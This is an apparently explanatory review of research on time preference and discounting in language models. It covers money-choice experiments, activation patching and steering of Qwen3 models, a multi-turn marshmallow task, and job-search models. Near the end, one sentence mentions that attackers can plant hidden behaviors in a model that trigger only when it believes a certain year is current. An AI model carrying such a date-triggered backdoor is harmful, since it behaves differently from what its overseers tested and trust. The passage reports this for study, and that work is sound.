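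Haiku 4.5 did respond to the amounts in Fish and colleagues' experiment, where its reliability score of 0.82 was well above chance. The format may explain the difference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' template asks for the choice before the reasons, so any reasons the model writes can't affect the choice. The phrasing may matter too. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a model's preference for the first-listed option varied with the prompt and seemed to be stronger when the prompt was phrased as a command.

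### No preference, or one that is hard to see?

These results could mean that the models have no time preference and answer according to whatever each prompt happens to suggest. They could also mean that the models have a time preference, but noise and role-play obscure it. In the second case, irrelevant changes to the prompt should matter mainly when the two options are close in value, and a large enough payoff should overcome them.

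The first reading fits the two Qwen3-4B versions better. Between them, they refused twenty times the money after a week, gave answers that contradicted their own reasoning, required less compensation for longer waits, and chose according to the order of the options when only one payment could arrive in time. Some of their habits are stable, such as choosing the larger sum when there is no deadline, but none works like a discount rate. Qwen3-8B is harder to judge. It requires more compensation for longer waits, as it should, but adding a persona made it accept a wait of almost four months for no gain.

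The second reading is more plausible for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mostly kept their answers when the order changed, and waited more often when waiting paid more. Mazeika and colleagues go further and conclude that models have coherent value systems that grow stronger with scale. Work on risky choices suggests that training matters as well as size. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested 20 models and found that the order and framing of the options affected conversational models but not those trained to reason. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor.

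But a stable answer does not have to come from a preference. A model that compares every offer with a 5 percent savings account will answer very consistently, and training in mathematics should make it more consistent still. *What Do LLMs Want?*, by Cook, Modig and colleagues, argues that language models don't want anything, but that training gives them tendencies similar to preferences. This seems right for the stronger models, as long as "similar" does not imply that the same tendency appears in every situation.

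Research on other kinds of choice suggests that a model's preferences depend heavily on the situation. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose between films. The rankings of four large models agreed closely across similar wordings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When the prompt asked for a recommendation to a general audience instead, the correlation fell to about 0.3, which is reasonable because that question is about other people's taste. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several underlying rankings predict a model's choices better than a single one.

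Discounting may work the same way, with a model showing one pattern when it advises a user, another when it imitates a survey participant and another when it plays a patient in treatment. If so, each pattern should hold when researchers change only the order or the labels. In the investment test, Claude Opus 4.7's pattern holds at every deadline when the order changes, and GPT-5.4's holds at most deadlines. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's pattern changes with the order once the question requires comparing a deadline with two dates.

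## Where a time preference is represented inside a model

A low k on a questionnaire can come from a discount rate, from a rule such as waiting for any gain above 15 percent, or from a habit of picking the larger number. Researchers often cannot tell which from the answers alone. If they have the model's weights, they can also examine and change the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. If a change at one point makes the model choose differently, the choice depends on something at that point.

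A model processes text one fragment, or token, at a time through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined in most detail, has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. For each token, it keeps a list of 2,560 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP step works on each token separately. All the intermediate numbers the model computes are called its activations.

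In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a phrase concerns the near or the distant future. This can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the choice shifts. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, to shift its answers in a chosen direction.

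Rios-Sialer and colleagues give an example of patching. Two prompts offered $20,000 in 6 months or $500,000 in 10 years, but only one set a deadline of 8 months. The model chose the $20,000 with the deadline and the $500,000 without it. The researchers then ran the prompt without the deadline, but replaced the residual stream just before the choice with the one from the deadline run. Patching at layer 20 had about a tenth of the full effect, but patching at layer 24 switched the model's choice to the $20,000. At layers 22 and 23, halfway through the change, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

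### Four methods and one attention layer

Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for time preference with four methods, and all four pointed to layers 17 to 35. The first was probing, using 300 pairs of phrases that contain no time words, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". The best probe, at layer 26, made one mistake on 120 test phrases, an accuracy of 99.2 percent. It also did well on phrases with explicit dates, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. But a probe at layer 0 was also right about 80 percent of the time, so word choice already reveals much of the distinction.

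Two of the other methods used attribution, which quickly estimates every component's effect from gradients. One test used phrases and the other used choices about money. The fourth method used patching on 71 pairs of money prompts. Replacing the attention output at layer 24 removed about 56 percent of the difference between the two runs, more than replacing any other single attention or MLP output. Suppose the model's score for the sooner payment minus its score for the later one is +4 with one prompt and −6 with the other. Removing 56 percent of that 10-point gap would move the +4 to −1.6, reversing the choice.

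Layers 17 to 35 are more than half of the model, so agreement on that range is weak evidence that the signal has a particular location. The attention output at layer 24, which patching and both attribution tests flagged, is a more precise finding. But even this signal has many small sources. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues scored individual attention heads and neurons, none accounted for as much as 1 percent of the total, and they call the circuit "highly diffuse". Patching replaces the output of all the heads in a layer at once, so it can have a large effect when no single head does.

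Layer 24 also matters for questions that involve no preference. When the researchers asked the model whether goals such as cooking a warm dinner or becoming a top chef were short-term or long-term, the same attention layer again had the largest effect. It may handle time in general, or it may just help the model choose between two answers. The surrounding layers also hold unrelated information. Probes at layers 19 to 31 detected with about 95 percent accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an error.

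Preferring the future is also different from obeying a deadline. In 57 of the 71 patching pairs, both prompts stated a deadline, so the experiment mostly shows where the model applies one. Ten pairs had no deadline in either prompt. In those, the main attention effect was at layers 21 and 22, and the MLPs mattered much less. Ten pairs is a very small sample, and it is the only patching evidence on how this model chooses between dated payments without a stated deadline.

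### From a time scale to a choice

To see how the model represents deadlines, Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded its activations on 4,588 prompts about money. Some prompts had no deadline, and the rest had deadlines ranging from one second to five centuries. They plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most. The activations clustered by deadline, and the clusters were arranged in order from seconds to centuries.

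The plots changed across the few fixed tokens that the chat format places between the user's turn and the model's. At the first token, which closes the user's message, the prompts were in order of deadline, but those that led to the sooner payment overlapped with those that led to the later one. Three tokens later, at the word that names the assistant as the next speaker, the prompts formed two separate groups according to the model's choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that, across these tokens, attention turns a graded time scale into a two-way choice. This could help explain how a model that represents deadlines in order can still choose according to the order in which the options are listed, as this one did when the deadline was one to five years.

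The researchers describe the plots as descriptive and ran no formal tests of how well the groups separate. At the last of these tokens, the two groups are already apart in the early layers, long before layer 20, where patching started to change the answer in the worked example. Because the deadline strongly affects which payment the model picks, the separation may partly reflect the deadline again. Still, the worked example gives the account some support, because patching mattered mainly at the tokens that state the deadline and at those around the start of the answer.

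### Steering the small model

A steering vector is usually the difference between two sets of activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how to make one for "myopia" in Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model. One prompt offers a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week. The researcher runs the model on this prompt twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient answer, then subtracts one set of activations from the other. The full procedure uses 250 such examples.

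Rios-Sialer and colleagues made their vector from the layer 26 activations for the 300 pairs of phrases. They then added it at various layers and strengths and tested the model on 20 new pairs of short-term and long-term phrases. Their score is the average log probability per token of the long-term phrase minus that of the short-term phrase. It rose by 1.22, from 0.17 without steering to 1.39 with the vector added at layer 22 with a strength of 50. Since e^1.22 is about 3.4, they report 3.4 times higher relative odds for the long-term option.

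The score is an average per token, so the 3.4 is a poor guide to how much more often the model would choose the long-term option. If both phrases had six tokens, for example, the odds of the whole long-term phrase against the short-term one would rise by a factor of 3.4⁶, or about 1,500. The figure also can't be used to estimate a discount rate, because the test compared phrases rather than dated payments.

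Steering also changed the model's free writing. Asked what a team facing a major challenge should focus on, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and about deadlines when steered towards the short term. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers to 13 such questions from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). Steering raised the average rating by up to 2.7 points and lowered it by up to 5.7. The researchers told Claude to look for time-related keywords, so some of the shift may be a change of vocabulary. At a steering strength of 60 the output became incoherent, and the researchers went no higher than 50 in the main tests.

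The signal was easiest to read at layer 26, but adding the vector from that layer had more effect earlier in the model. At a strength of 20, the vector raised the score by 0.55 when added at layer 19 or 21, and by 0.23 when added at layer 26. A plausible explanation is that the model's choice is mostly settled by layer 26, so the signal is easy to read there but adding the vector comes too late to change much.

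### Money choices in a larger model

That explanation doesn't fully apply to Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Michal Mráz and Justin Shenk, who also worked on the earlier study, found that the best layers to read from were between 24 and 32. Steering had its largest effect on choices between phrases at layers 44 and 48. For money choices, the largest effect was at layer 32 in a repeat with random sampling. The best layer for steering seems to depend on both the model and the task.

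The money choices make this the more useful steering experiment for questions about discounting. The vector came from phrases about plans and priorities, but it also changed the advice the model gave a user who could take one sum now or a larger one later. Mráz and Shenk estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model recommended waiting, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. These are the results at layer 40:

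| Steering | Required ratio of later to sooner sum | Share of answers that wait |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.3 | 36% |
| None | 2.7 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.1 | 80% |

When pushed towards the long term, the model would wait ten years for about $1.80 per dollar available now, which implies an annual discount rate of roughly 6 percent. When pushed towards the short term, it turned down even $100 per dollar, which implies a rate above 58 percent. Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects, which weren't consistently in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the shift comes from something specific to the vector, not just from disturbing the model.

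It is much less clear whether that something is a discount rate. Mráz and Shenk note that the long-term phrases also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so the vector may also represent those qualities. They fitted no discount function, and neither parameter of the quasi-hyperbolic function, β or δ, can explain the change on its own. A change in β would multiply the required sum by the same factor at every delay. The required sums under the two pushes differed by a median factor of 4.9, but by a factor of more than 56 at ten years. The effect of a change in δ would compound with delay, and the factor had already reached at least 4.9 at some delay of 90 days or less. Compounded over five years, it would far exceed 100, the largest ratio offered, yet ten years was the only delay at which the model refused every offer.

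The pushes were also large. The strongest was more than a third as long as the residual stream vector it was added to, and a push that size could affect much else in the model. On a travel-planning test, a moderate push towards the long term made itineraries more sensible, while the strongest one made them worse. Mráz and Shenk did not compare steering with telling the model to think long-term.

All of this evidence comes from one family of models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list their use of one model and one financial task among their main limitations, although they repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In all nine, attention had its largest effect 60 to 70 percent of the way through the model. But patching the best attention layer restored about 90 percent of the original choice signal in the smallest models and only 18 to 30 percent in those with 4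 billion weights or more. The figures for the smallest models are unreliable because these models barely distinguished the two prompts to begin with. If the trend is real, a single layer will explain even less in a much larger model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 made some of the most stable choices in the deadline test, but outside researchers cannot check this in either model because the developers do not release the weights.

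### A direction for risk that also changes patience

Changing a model's risk preference can also change its time preference. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) searched several models for a direction that separates cautious from risk-seeking answers, and found one that ordered the models' lottery choices by risk. Pushing the models towards risk seeking along this direction lowered their implied discount rates, making them more patient, and pushing them towards caution raised the rates. This is the opposite of the pattern in people, where more cautious people tend to be more patient. The same push had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models divided money with someone else, so it did not change all economic choices equally.

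Doubt about payment could produce this link between caution about risk and impatience without any time preference. Suppose a chooser who doesn't discount at all thinks a payment due in a year has a 10 percent chance of never arriving. If every dollar is worth the same to them, they need about $111 in a year to match $100 now. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount, which makes them cautious about risk, they need about $123. The more cautious chooser looks more impatient, although both care equally about the future. Leng and Nguyen similarly conclude that the models have learned a probabilistic relationship between risk and patience.

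How researchers build the vector may matter. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) compares two approaches in Google's Gemma-2-9B. One contrasts words about risk with words about safety, and the other uses the model's own behavior, including the sure amounts it treats as equal in value to particular gambles. The equivalent for time would be a vector built from a model's indifference points, which would be tied more closely to discounting than one built from phrases about firefighting and culture-building.

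A still simpler possibility is that Leng and Nguyen's direction makes large sums more attractive. The risky option in a lottery usually has the bigger prize, and the patient option in a money choice always has the bigger payment, so a preference for large numbers would look like both risk seeking and patience. Choices about paying money would distinguish this preference from patience. A more patient payer would rather pay $100 now than $110 in a month, whereas a model that favors larger numbers would choose to pay $110.

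## Waiting and searching over many steps

In the experiments described so far, a model that chooses the later payment has nothing more to do. Real waiting is often harder because the smaller reward stays available the whole time. Researchers at Carleton University used a version of the marshmallow test to see whether language models keep waiting in that situation. Cook, Modig and colleagues used a job search, where patience means turning down an offer in the hope of a better one.

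### The marshmallow task

In the Stanford experiments that Walter Mischel and colleagues published in 1972, a child sat alone with a treat. The child could have it at any time, or get two by waiting until the experimenter came back. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, turned this into a task with 20 steps. At each step, a program sends the model the number of simulated minutes that have passed, out of 20, and the model must answer "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns 1 point and ends the run, while waiting to the end earns 2. No real time passes, but the transcript grows with every step and includes the model's earlier answers.

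The researchers varied four things, which gave 64 combinations. The model played a child, an adult, a senior or no particular age. The prompt described the model as craving sweets, liking them or feeling neutral about them, or didn't mention its feelings about them. The model either saw what other agents in the room had done or was alone. The prompt either required or allowed the model to use a tool for asking itself questions before answering.

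In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, the same three researchers ran the task 19,200 times on one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the larger study, they ran it 84,540 times on eight models. The two data sets probably overlap, because both have exactly 15 invalid runs and their counts of Gemini claims are close. The Gemini experiment had 4,619 claims, and the larger study has 4,545 after leaving out those whose stated reasons fit no category. If the larger study does contain the earlier runs, the other seven models claimed the single marshmallow in about 14 percent of their runs, compared with 24 percent for Gemini.

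Bogdanov and colleagues report an overall claim rate of 17.6 percent, but they also count 14,025 claims in 84,540 runs, which is 16.6 percent. The higher figure seems to be an average over the 512 combinations of model and condition, each weighted equally, which can differ from the rate over all runs when some combinations have more runs than others. The paper's overall completion rate of 82.45 percent is consistent with equal weighting, since it is exactly midway between the average rates for agents who were alone (82.18 percent) and agents who saw others (82.72 percent).

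Most of the models are small or cheap, and all are now old. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, and the newest models, such as DeepSeek 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, came out in summer 2025. GPT-4o mini produced only 15 of the labeled claims, while DeepSeek 3.1 produced 3,350, so the pooled results hide large differences between models.

### Survival curves and hazard rates

A single completion rate doesn't show when agents give up, so the researchers used two tools from medical statistics. A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent claims at a given step if it has waited until then. The share still waiting after each step is the previous share multiplied by 1 minus that step's hazard rate.

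In the Gemini experiment, 12.5 percent of agents claimed at the first step. About 13 percent of the remaining agents claimed later, an average hazard of less than 1 percent per step, and the survival curve ended at 0.759. Across the eight models, 6.2 percent of agents claimed at the first step, and the average hazard after that was also below 1 percent per step.

Even a small chance of claiming at each step adds up over a long task. An agent with a constant 1 percent chance per step would fail in 18 percent of 20-step runs, slightly more often than the eight models did.

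The pooled hazard can also fall without any individual agent becoming more patient. Suppose half the agents have a 20 percent chance of claiming at every step and the other half never claim. The pooled hazard starts at 10 percent and falls to about 5 percent after five steps, because most of the impatient agents have left. Since the personas differ so much, some of the early spike in the pooled data must come from this sorting.

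Bogdanov and colleagues write that agents who claimed typically did so at about minute 17, which can't be right. The average wait across all runs was 16.47 steps. The 82.45 percent of agents who waited to the end contribute 15.67 steps to that average, even if each is counted as waiting only 19 steps. That leaves an average of about 4.6 steps for the agents who claimed. If half of them had waited until minute 17, their average would have been at least 8.5 steps.

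### Personas, questions and other agents

Both papers report their results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 8.65 for playing a child means that the odds of claiming at any step are 8.65 times the odds when playing an adult, so a 1 percent chance of claiming at a given step would become about 8 percent.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
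| Senior instead of adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Likes sweets instead of craving them | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Neutral about sweets instead of craving them | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| No stated feeling instead of craving | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Must question itself instead of may | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Alone instead of seeing other agents | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The personas affected the results far more than anything else did. When the researchers removed both the persona's age and its feeling about sweets, nearly every agent waited to the end, both in the Gemini experiment and across the eight models. So the results mostly show models playing characters who might be expected to give in. Personas also shifted answers in the single money choices described earlier, but in those the models had some tendency to take the sooner payment even without a persona.

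The reasons the agents gave before claiming also suggest role-play. Bogdanov and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash sort these reasons into seven categories, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 200. Agents playing children cited impulse or craving in 54 percent of their claims, while agents playing seniors gave a cost-benefit argument in 64 percent of theirs. In the last six minutes, agents cited fatigue in 20 percent of claims. Language models don't get tired, and the researchers think the models had most likely learned how people talk about self-control.

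Models without a persona wait so often that the task can't measure whether a model is fairly patient or extremely patient. Training data probably also includes many accounts of the marshmallow test, which usually treat waiting as the success.

The researchers expected that making agents question themselves at every step would help them wait, but it didn't. In the Gemini experiment, 74.1 percent of the agents that had to question themselves waited to the end, compared with 77.6 percent of those that could choose whether to. The effect was much smaller across the eight models. The researchers speculate that the questions draw attention to the temptation, as thinking about the taste of a treat did for the Stanford children.

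Bogdanov and colleagues link more elaborate reasoning to self-contradiction. They ranked the reasons given for claiming by how often words such as "because", "if" and "but" appeared in them. In the top quarter, 1.9 percent contained a contradiction, compared with 0.4 percent in the bottom quarter. But the correlation is only 0.04, and the test counts any text as a contradiction if it includes both a statement for waiting and a statement for eating. It would count "It's better to wait, but I'll eat", which is a normal way to describe giving in.

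The two papers disagree about whether the presence of other agents affects waiting. In the Gemini experiment, being alone lowered the odds of claiming at each step by 22 percent, and the researchers concluded that seeing others raises the temptation. But 76.3 percent of lone agents waited to the end, compared with 75.4 percent of the others. An odds ratio can look large despite such a small difference in outcome if most agents are nearly certain to wait or nearly certain to claim. The larger study found no effect across eight models, so it gives no reason to think that company makes models in general less patient. Company did change the stated reasons, since 5 percent of the claims by agents who could see others cited what those others had done.

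### Why present bias does not explain late claims

A fixed present bias can't explain why a model continues past the first step and then takes one marshmallow instead of waiting for two, though the choice looks like present bias. These later claims made up about half of Gemini's claims and 65 percent of those across the eight models.

Suppose an agent applies the same β and δ at every step. With n steps left, the two marshmallows are worth 2βδⁿ to it and the single one is worth 1. If β is 0.85 and δ is 0.98 per step, waiting is worth 1.13 with 20 steps to go, 1.39 with 10 to go and 1.67 with one to go. The value of waiting rises as the end gets closer, so an agent that waits at the first step should wait at all the others, whatever its β and δ. If δ is 0.97 instead, waiting is worth only 0.92 with 20 steps to go, and the agent eats immediately.

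The same is true of the hyperbolic function, because 2/(1 + kn) also rises as n falls. It also makes no difference whether the agent foresees its own bias. If waiting is worthwhile at the start, the agent will prefer to wait at every later step too, so it has no lapse to foresee.

In the reversal at the beginning of this reference, the smaller payment was a year away when the chooser made the plan, and present bias took effect only when that payment became immediate. The marshmallow is immediate from the first step, so the bias has its full effect at once. Present bias can cause a late lapse if the immediate reward grows, as in the earlier example where the naive owner spent the voucher in the third week, but in the marshmallow task the immediate reward is 1 at every step.

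An agent that waits at the first step prefers two marshmallows at minute 20 to one now. If it discounts at all, it values one marshmallow at minute 10 less than one now, so it must also prefer two at minute 20 to one at minute 10. If it then eats the one marshmallow at minute 10, it has reversed that preference. The agent is inconsistent over time, but for some reason other than a fixed present bias.

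Such a reversal could be rational in people who are uncertain about the wait. McGuire and Kable (2012), in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience*, point out that someone who doesn't know how long a delay will last may be right to give up partway through. Suppose a wait is equally likely to last 2 minutes or 60. At first, the chooser has an even chance of a reward within 2 minutes. If none has come by then, another 58 minutes remain, and leaving may be the best choice. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* applies this idea to the marshmallow test, where the children didn't know when the experimenter would return. The models did not face this uncertainty, because the program counted the minutes for them.

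The remaining explanations are noise, role-play and a changing state. Noise is the simplest explanation for scattered late claims. The researchers set the temperature to 0.5, so the program drew each answer partly at random, and an occasional unlikely draw is enough to produce a hazard below 1 percent. In one published run, GPT-4o mini, playing an adult who felt neutral about sweets, waited through minute 16 and then claimed at minute 17. It's hard to see what kind of discounting would make the last three minutes harder to wait through than the first 17.

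With constant noise, a model that was still waiting would be equally likely to claim in each minute, but Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, a coding model from Mistral, had a second rise in claims between minutes 14 and 19, when discounting predicts that waiting should be easiest. Their weights stayed fixed during the run, but the transcript grew, and all its talk about waiting could make a reply about being tired of waiting more likely. Some late claims may also have come from confusion about the rules, which appeared mainly in the last minutes but accounted for only 1.6 percent of all claims.

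Claiming the reward at the first step fits a fixed present bias, but the bias would have to be very large. If the 20 minutes are taken literally, δ makes almost no difference at any ordinary discount rate, so the agent eats immediately only if 2β is below 1, which means a β below 0.5. The lowest β calculated earlier from Fish and colleagues' money choices was about 0.99. A model told that it is a child who craves sweets may well behave as if β were below 0.5, but that β would describe the character it is playing.

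### Searching for a job

Cook and colleagues used a standard model of job search, published by John McCall in 1970, to estimate a discount factor from a problem that unfolds over time. Each day, an unemployed worker receives one job offer. The worker can accept it and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse it, collect a benefit for the day and see another offer tomorrow. The prompt gives the average and spread of the offers and a daily chance of dying, and instructs the language model to maximize its lifetime income.

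The best strategy is to accept any offer above a certain cutoff, called the reservation wage. A more patient worker has a higher one, because holding out costs money today and pays off later. If w* is the reservation wage and b the benefit, refusing an offer of exactly w* costs w* − b today. In return, tomorrow's offer may be better, and the improvement would then last for every day after that. A dollar a day starting tomorrow is worth d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), where d is the effective discount factor, meaning δ multiplied by the daily chance of survival. At the reservation wage, the cost equals the benefit:

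w* − b = d/(1 − d) × G.

G is the average amount by which tomorrow's offer will exceed w*, counting any lower offer as zero. (Cook and colleagues write β for the discount factor, but their model contains no present bias.)

Suppose the benefit is $100 a day and every wage from $100 to $300 is equally likely. Someone who accepts anything above $200 has a half chance of a better offer tomorrow, which would be $50 better on average, so G is $25. The equation becomes 100 = 25 × d/(1 − d), and d is 0.80. These are the results for other cutoffs:

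| Reservation wage | G | Effective daily discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $81.00 | 0.20 |
| $150 | $56.25 | 0.47 |
| $200 | $25.00 | 0.80 |
| $250 | $6.25 | 0.96 |
| $273.50 | $1.76 | 0.99 |

Cook and colleagues found each model's cutoff by showing it a range of offers in separate prompts and recording which ones it accepted. They tested eight open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters with many combinations of benefit, wages and risk. They also disguised the job search as the sale of a good and as the sale of a financial asset, because many models had immediately recognized McCall's problem. The story spans many days, but each answer is a single choice with no earlier offers in the transcript. The experiment therefore tests whether a model has a sensible strategy for waiting, unlike the marshmallow task, which tests whether it keeps waiting.

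### What the discount factors mean

The average discount factors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, which seems to show extreme impatience. At a daily factor of 0.8, a dollar due in 30 days is worth about a tenth of a cent today. Nobody who discounted that steeply would recommend waiting a year for an extra $5, but several newer models did so in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

The instructions make it even harder to read these numbers as a time preference. A worker who maximizes lifetime income discounts future pay only for the chance of dying. If that chance is 1 percent a day, d should be 0.99, and the worker in the example above should reject offers below about $273.50. A model that accepts $200 has either failed to work out the answer or used a rule of thumb, such as accepting any offer above the average.

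Present bias can't account for the gap either. In the same example, a naive worker with β = 0.85 would have a reservation wage only about 30 cents lower, because nearly all the gains and losses from the decision lie in the future and β reduces both equally. To bring the reservation wage down to $200, β would have to be about 0.013.

The way the cutoffs changed with the details of the problem also suggests that the models used rules of thumb. The cutoffs rose with the average wage and usually with the benefit, as they should. But they barely changed with the chance of dying, which determines how long a better wage would last. Only OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, showed a clear response, and its cutoff rose when death was more likely. In the two versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 that reason in writing, a typical increase in the average wage raised the cutoff by $47 or $48, while a typical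 increase in the benefit raised it by only about $4.

A real discount factor should also stay the same when the story changes. Cook and colleagues' regressions give these estimates for a typical problem, among the cases in which they could calculate a discount factor:

| Model | Selling an asset | Looking for a job |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
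| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Gemma 3 and Phi 4 look equally patient when they are selling an asset. When they are looking for a job, Gemma becomes much more patient and Phi much less, even though the two problems are mathematically the same. No single discount factor therefore describes either model. Cook and colleagues suggest that the shifts may reflect what each model has learned about McCall's job-search problem.

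Fictional biographies, by contrast, had almost no effect on the answers. The marshmallow personas probably had more influence because they described a craving for the thing on offer, while a biography has little bearing on which wage to accept. Steering Phi 4 along a direction for risk tolerance moved its discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but the same method had no effect on Gemma 3.

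### Choices that no discount factor can explain

Many answers don't imply any discount factor. A model counted as having a reservation wage only if it accepted high offers more often than low ones, its choices fit a cutoff better than a constant acceptance rate, and it made errors less than half the time on each side of the cutoff. Gemma 3, the largest model, met these criteria nearly every time, while Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost every offer and seldom met them.

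A model's cutoff may be clear but still make no sense. Suppose a model accepts $90 a day when the benefit is $100. It loses $10 today and every day after, and also gives up the chance of a better offer. No degree of impatience can justify this, because refusing is better both now and later. In the equation, w* − b is negative, but the other side can't be negative. This was a common reason for failure. A model can also be too choosy. In the example with a 1 percent chance of dying each day, holding out for $280 would require a δ slightly above 1.

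Cook and colleagues' regressions include 5,919 cutoffs, of which only 3,719 (63 percent) have a matching discount factor. The share was 81 percent for Gemma 3 and 68 percent for Phi 4, but only about 43 percent for the two Phi 4 reasoning models. The average discount factors of 0.2 to 0.8 leave out the cutoffs without a match, so they make the models look more coherent than they were.

These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and a current frontier model could probably solve McCall's equation. It would look almost perfectly patient, because the instructions call for that. Agents that search for real information may have a related problem with knowing when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that telling agents about a step limit made them stop at the limit instead of when the evidence warranted it.

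## How to test whether a model keeps to an earlier choice

No published study appears to have asked a language model to choose between two dated payments and then asked it again once the first date arrived. Bogdanov and colleagues describe their marshmallow task as a test of temporal consistency, but it offers an immediate reward at every step, so the model never chooses between two future rewards. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* compares near choices with distant ones, but collects both answers at the same time. The direct test would take few resources to run, and most of this section explains how to design it and interpret the results.

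### Is a second question necessary?

A discount curve comes from answers given in one sitting, so it tests stationarity but not time consistency. In Halevy's main experiment, about a third of the students met only one of these two conditions.

There is a good argument for skipping the second question when testing a language model. Suppose a model picks $110 in 60 days over $100 in 30 days, but picks $100 now over $110 in 30 days. A month later, a researcher opens a new conversation and asks again about "$100 now or $110 in 30 days". The weights and the wording are the same, and nothing remains of the earlier conversation, so the model must give the same probabilities as before. Time invariance therefore holds automatically. Since any two of Halevy's conditions imply the third, a model that violates stationarity must also violate time consistency, in this case by taking the $100 after first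 choosing to wait for the $110.

This argument is valid, but it depends on the wording. Suppose the question gives calendar dates instead, "$100 on March 31 or $110 on April 30", and the prompt doesn't give today's date. The text is then identical on March 1 and March 31, so the model must give the same probabilities on both days. Time consistency now holds automatically, but only because nothing in the prompt shows that the $100 has become immediate. So with the same weights, a reversal can be guaranteed under one wording and impossible under the other. A model's behavior in practice will depend on whether its prompt contains delays, dates or both.

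### Dates, updates and earlier answers

The argument also fails if the prompt or the model changes between the two questions. Many chat systems insert the current date into the system prompt, which contains instructions the user may never see. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) changed only this date, day by day through 2024, for nine open models. The date was irrelevant to the answers, but accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on math problems. GPT-5.1's accuracy varied by up to 4 points within one week, while two runs with the same date always gave identical scores.

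These are extremes from a whole year of dates. For the model that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues examined most closely, the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78 percent of the average accuracy, about the same as from shuffling the answer options. But accuracy does not capture some of the changes, because answers that become wrong cancel out answers that become right. The effect also had no consistent direction, as a given date moved two models' accuracy the same way only 51 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. An irrelevant date could therefore make a model's money choices less stable, but there is no reason to expect it to shift them toward the sooner payment.

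A date can matter much more if a model has learned to react to it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) notes that attackers can create hidden behaviors that appear only when the model treats a certain year as the current one. Such a model isn't time invariant, even though its weights are fixed. The paper also found that a system prompt could make models state a chosen year with up to 94.6 percent accuracy, but didn't change the sense of the current year they had learned from ordinary training text. A model that correctly repeats that today is March 31 may still not treat a payment due that day as immediate.

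A simpler problem is that a model update can change the advice. In the tests by Fish and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet required about $110.40 in a year to give up $100 now, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet required about $105.90. If a product switched from the older model to the newer one, a user who asked before and after the switch whether to take $100 now or $108 in a year would get opposite advice. Neither model would have reversed its own choice, and the change is towards patience, which is the opposite of what present bias would cause.

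Leaving an earlier answer visible has the opposite effect and hides reversals. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then let it answer each one again. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". When they added no new information, the model never changed an answer it could see, but their averages imply that it changed about 12 percent of those it couldn't. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

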